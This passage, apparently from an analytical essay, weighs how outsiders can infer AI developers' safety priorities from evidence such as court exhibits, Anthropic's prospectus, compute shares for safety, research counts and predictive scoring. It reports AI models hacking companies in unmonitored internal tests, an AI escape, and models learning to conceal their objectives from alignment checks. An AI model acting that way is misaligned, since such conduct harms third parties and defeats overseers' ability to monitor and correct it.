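| Reward signal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Launch criteria used by staff | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Internal document revealed by a court or a leak | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
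| Default setting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Stock-market filing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| System card | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Published share of computing power spent on safety | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Safety framework that no event has tested | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Research papers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Highlighted benchmarks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
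| Mission statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are judgments, and a one-point difference means little. Costly decisions rank first because they are hard to fake and visible to outsiders, as when Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. They don't get the maximum score because the developer knows that people are watching, and because fear of a lawsuit can lead to the same choice as concern for safety.

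Defaults rank above refusals as evidence because somebody at the company has to pick a default, whereas training can produce a refusal that nobody wanted. System cards rank above research papers because a bad result in a card concerns a product the company is trying to sell. A mission statement scores zero for verifiability, even though anyone can read it, because reading it doesn't help an outsider confirm that the company has the goal it states.

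The total scores can mislead, because a reward signal that nobody outside the company has seen still scores 7, even though outsiders learn nothing from it. Without the column for checking, reward signals and launch criteria would lead the table with 7 points out of 8. The artifacts that most shape a model are therefore the ones outsiders are least able to examine.

Developers have ordinary reasons for this secrecy. A rival could copy a good reward signal, and a published pass mark would make it embarrassing to launch a model that missed it. But the secrecy also skews what outsiders learn. OpenAI described the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training only after the update had gone wrong, so the public knows more about that failed signal than about the many that presumably worked.

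### Documents that courts bring out

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business went to trial in a California federal court in spring 2026. The exhibits included a private journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that Brockman told Musk OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and, days later, privately asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry dates from 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Brockman testified that his stake in the company was now worth almost $30 billion.

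Brockman can't have written the journal entry to impress a jury nine years later, so it is good evidence that he was thinking about his own wealth at the time. It is much weaker evidence of why OpenAI changed its structure, because a founder can want to be rich and also believe in the mission, and a journal records one person's thoughts, not a company's decision. Musk's lawyers also chose which entries to emphasise.

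Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that a defence lawyer told the jury all the documents supported Altman and none supported Musk. Both sides were selecting from the same files, so anyone using court exhibits as evidence should look at what each side's lawyers left out, which is possible only when the court publishes the full set. Other exhibits suggested that Musk had largely drafted OpenAI's mission. If so, its wording is partly evidence of Musk's goals, and he left the board in 2018.

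Lawsuits over harm to users may eventually produce more relevant documents. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors and using New Mexico's case against Meta as a template. So far these are allegations, which a plaintiff can make before seeing any internal records.

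An earlier case shows what such records might add. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who killed himself alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. If the company's logs confirm this, OpenAI was tracking the danger but not acting on it. To learn whether anyone chose to let flagged conversations continue, a court would also need the messages in which staff decided what should happen when a message was flagged.

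### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it contains false statements or omits important facts. The risk of a lawsuit makes lying expensive, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to list every danger they can think of, so the length of the list shows little about what worries the company.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the risks take up about 30% of the document but appear mainly as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. Chakravorti, who compiles a register of harms from AI, would like companies to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else. The omissions are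 weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities because a prospectus is meant to warn investors.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) reviews the company's progress under five headings, including shared prosperity and the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress "on faith". One of her examples is a team in Burkina Faso that used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. System cards lack this kind of evidence about benefits. But Anthropic picked the examples, and a handful of successes can't show whether people are better off overall.

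The most useful parts of the prospectus are admissions that Anthropic had little reason to make elsewhere. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models do a growing share of its research, "including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic added that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company also conceded that people had already got around some of its safeguards.

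Two months earlier, in its risk report, Anthropic had judged the danger from misalignment to be low. The two positions are compatible, since a low risk can be rising and hard to measure. But the safety staff were explaining why the models were safe enough to use, while the lawyers were protecting the company from investors who might later say they hadn't been warned. A claim is therefore more credible if it appears in both documents than if it appears only in the one whose purpose it serves.

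Investors may also be put off by a company that is willing to sacrifice profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic presents itself to the public as more willing to make sacrifices than it does to its shareholders, and an outsider who reads only one version will be misled about how much it would give up.

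The prospectus is also the best public evidence of who would decide. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of a committee the founders are expected to control.

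The trust can't be sure of the four votes it needs for a majority unless the founders agree. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes for the shareholders' three seats, and Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's founders evidently preferred to keep control themselves rather than leave it to the trustees or the stock market, which protects the mission from investors for as long as the founders want to protect it.

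### Where the computing power goes

Computing power is scarce enough in AI companies that giving some to one team usually means refusing another, but it is easy to announce how a company will divide it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

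Even with more than three years left to keep the promise, a company that meant to keep it would probably not have refused early requests and then closed the team. The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because 20% of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023 would be a shrinking share of its total as it bought more.

Anthropic estimated that it used about 6% of its research and development computing for safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026, and about 12% for research led by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company released the estimate with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which it proposed that developers report such figures regularly. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if the industry agrees to slow down.

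A percentage doesn't show how large the budget is. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, and the July week was typical, safety work would have used about $600 million. The true figure is lower because much of the spending went to serving customers.

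Fast growth also means that safety's share of computing power can fall while the amount rises. If a company's research computing quadruples in a year while the share for safety falls from 12% to 6%, the safety teams have twice as much computing power as before. The amount indicates how much safety research they can do, but the share is better evidence of the company's priorities. A share of 6% is still hard to judge alone, since a safety experiment may need far less computing power than training a new model.

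Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the safety monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% to its computing needs. Monitoring therefore takes about a sixth of the total. OpenAI's figure describes the extra computing needed to supervise its models, while Anthropic's describes the share of its research devoted to safety, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI cares three times as much about safety as Anthropic does.

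Comparisons will stay unreliable until companies use the same definitions. Research that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully improves both safety and the product, so a company could count it as either safety or product work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the computing used by every job and the job's purpose, so that auditors can check the totals. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat and that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error could be as large as the share that Anthropic reported for safety.

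### What companies publish research about

Research papers show what a company lets its scientists work on and publish. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They split the credit for joint papers between the institutions involved, then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of risk. The percentages in the table are shares of each group's total output after this split.

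| Area of risk | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Influence on behaviour, including sycophancy | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
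| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Strauss and colleagues emphasise that only 4% of company papers covered any of these areas, compared with 6% of university papers. They conclude that companies neglect the risks of products already in use and concentrate on aligning and testing models before release.

The detailed figures support a narrower conclusion, because the gap between companies and universities varies by topic. Companies devoted a much smaller share of their published work than universities did to medicine and misinformation, but twice the share to accuracy, which matters to nearly every customer. The shares for influence on behaviour were almost equal. Like companies, universities hardly studied addictive or flattering chatbots, though they had no commercial reason to avoid the subject. Overall, companies devoted more of their output to safety and reliability, at 16% compared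 with 12% for universities.

Strauss and colleagues give two reasons for the companies' choices. Findings about harm from a product can hurt sales or help someone suing the company, and many safety researchers care most about future catastrophes. A company avoiding embarrassing findings would publish much the same papers as one worried about extinction, so the counts can't distinguish the two motives. The researchers also excluded system cards, and their keyword search missed work that uses other terms and research that companies didn't publish. The number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been protecting its results from competitors.

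### Models that only the developer uses

The developer's own use of its models would be especially good evidence, because the developer has no customer or reviewer to impress, but outsiders mostly hear about it after an accident. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests, which ran without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. OpenAI had also deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

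Developers have a good reason to remove some protections during these tests, since a classifier that blocks hacking would prevent them from learning how well a model can hack. This reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because staff can watch a model without stopping it. A developer that leaves monitoring off has either overlooked the danger or decided that watching was not worth the effort. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, argued based on the incidents that developers' published safety tests may not have matched the conditions in which they were using the models.

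Anthropic's August risk report includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use, along with a list of the monitoring's limitations. Outsiders now have more information than before, but they have to rely on Anthropic's description.

Withholding a model is weaker evidence of caution when the model already speeds up its maker's research than when its only value comes from sales. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some of the debate is about keeping such models for internal use only. A company that did so would protect the public from misuse and lose sales, but it could still use the model to build the next one.

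### When developers manage the evidence

If outsiders start judging developers by certain artifacts, developers have a reason to improve those artifacts without changing anything else. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control behaviour. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Meta's use of a specially tuned model on Chatbot Arena is an example.

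Richard Ren and colleagues found a similar problem with safety tests in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined standard capability test results into a single score for each of dozens of models, then measured how closely safety test results correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including those of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model. For some other tests, the correlation was weak or negative. For instance, more capable models did worse on a test that penalises knowledge useful for making weapons, so improvement on a test like that is less likely to be a side effect of greater capability.

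One answer to Goodhart's law is to use many artifacts, since it is harder to manage all of them consistently. This works only if different people or pressures produce them. A communications team can quickly make a mission statement, a benefit report and a launch announcement agree, but it can't easily make them agree with a court exhibit, the default settings and users' experience.

Outsiders can also give more weight to disclosures that the developer didn't plan, such as Meta's leaked rules for its chatbots. But leaks and lawsuits tend to follow scandals, so they make companies look worse than a random sample of documents would. Managers who have seen a colleague's journal read out in court may stop writing down their doubts, which would make future exhibits less informative.

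A third answer is to look at changes in reported scores instead of their levels. If a company exaggerates its safety score by 20 points every year, a reported fall from 80 to 70 reflects a true fall from 60 to 50. This stops working when the score suddenly becomes more important, because the company may start exaggerating more. A reported rise in the year before a stock-market listing therefore deserves more suspicion than one in an ordinary year.

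None of this helps much if the developer also chooses who checks the evidence. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). It did let METR test Mythos 5.1, which came out that month, and says it will give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems. A developer may have good reasons to turn down one tester, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission has to worry about losing it.

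Trying to look good on a measure isn't always harmful, either. If a developer can most easily look careful by being careful, it will take the same precautions whether it cares about safety or only about appearances. Outsiders would learn less about its values, but its users would be just as safe.

### Did the artifact predict what happened next?

A claim about operative values should predict behaviour, so one can judge an artifact by whether it improves predictions. An observer writes down the probability of some later event, first without using the artifact and then with it. The error of each prediction is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). An artifact is useful if it reduces the error on average.

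The table applies this to three artifacts from earlier sections, with invented probabilities.

| Artifact | Later event | Probability without it | Probability with it | Did the event happen? | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise in May 2025 to let deception block a launch | OpenAI holds back a major model partly over deception by the end of 2026 | 20% | 40% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
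| Anthropic's commitment in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Anthropic still has the commitment at the end of 2026 | 50% | 80% | No | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Meta's 2024 annual report on its dependence on advertising | Meta uses AI chats to choose advertisements by the end of 2025 | 80% | 90% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |

OpenAI's promise would have helped an observer who believed it, but it would have been less useful for predicting the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The promise set no pass mark, so it was consistent with either releasing the model or withholding it.

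Anthropic's commitment would have made the observer's prediction worse. The footnote the company added in October 2024, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival did, was a better guide. Companies write such exceptions because they can imagine using them, so the exceptions may predict what they do better than the promises they qualify.

An accurate artifact can be nearly useless if its contents are already widely known. Meta's annual report moved the prediction in the right direction, but only slightly, because almost everyone already knew how Meta made its money.

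These scores use probabilities chosen after the events, so they can easily be biased towards a favourite artifact. A fair test needs many more than three predictions, all recorded beforehand. Anthropic's safety roadmap provides some. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of doing so by the deadline of 1 January 2027. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reported that it had completed the goal on 6 October.

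Someone who trusted that goal would have predicted the outcome correctly. But Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result itself. Meeting the goal required money and skilled staff, which Anthropic has, so we can't infer from this success whether it would meet a goal that delayed a launch.

### A worked example: Anthropic and AI that does AI research

An analyst can use several artifacts together by setting out how the developer's goals conflicted, what options it had, what it believed, what it chose and what else could explain the choice. It makes sense to update an opinion of the developer only after doing this. Anthropic's decision to keep automating its own research in 2026 is a useful case because much of the evidence became public within a few months.

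Anthropic wants a safe transition to powerful AI, and it also wants to stay at the frontier. These goals conflict when models start to build their successors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, using models to build their successors is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company would lose to its rivals without it.

The company could have paused the work alone, slowed it down until its monitoring improved, or continued while asking the whole industry to slow down. It could afford a short pause because, by Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand. A long pause would have been harder because the company had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing.

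Anthropic's recorded beliefs about the danger are mixed. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate covers AI as a whole, but the relevant figure for this decision is how much a pause by Anthropic would reduce the danger. In August the company judged the risk from misalignment in its own models to be low, but in October it admitted that it might become less able to measure alignment. It has not published an estimate of what a pause would have achieved, so nobody can use this decision to calculate how much weight it gives to a catastrophe.

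Constantin reported that when OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same, although its own models had hacked three companies in tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also made clear in the prospectus that it won't slow down alone.

The choice has at least three plausible explanations, and all of them could be true. Anthropic may have put its commercial position first, weeks before it planned to sell shares. It may have believed that a pause would only hand the lead to a more careless company. Or it may have judged that its incidents were less serious than OpenAI's and that its existing safeguards were good enough.

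Suppose an observer starts with a 50% belief that Anthropic would give up its place at the frontier to reduce the risk of catastrophe, then sees it continue rather than pause. If a company willing to give up its place would have continued with a probability of 50%, and an unwilling one with a probability of 90%, the likelihood ratio is 0.56 and the observer's belief falls to 36%. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument against pausing alone might raise the willing company's probability of continuing to 80%, in which case the ratio is 0.89 and the belief falls only to 47%.

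The two observers agree about what Anthropic did but disagree about how likely a company that cared most about catastrophe would have been to do the same. Minutes from August could narrow that disagreement if they showed whether anyone had proposed a pause and, if so, why the others rejected it. Anthropic's response to a serious offer from its rivals to slow down together would also help, if the offer came while Anthropic was ahead. A company worried about careless competitors should accept, while one that mainly wanted to win would look for a reason to refuse.
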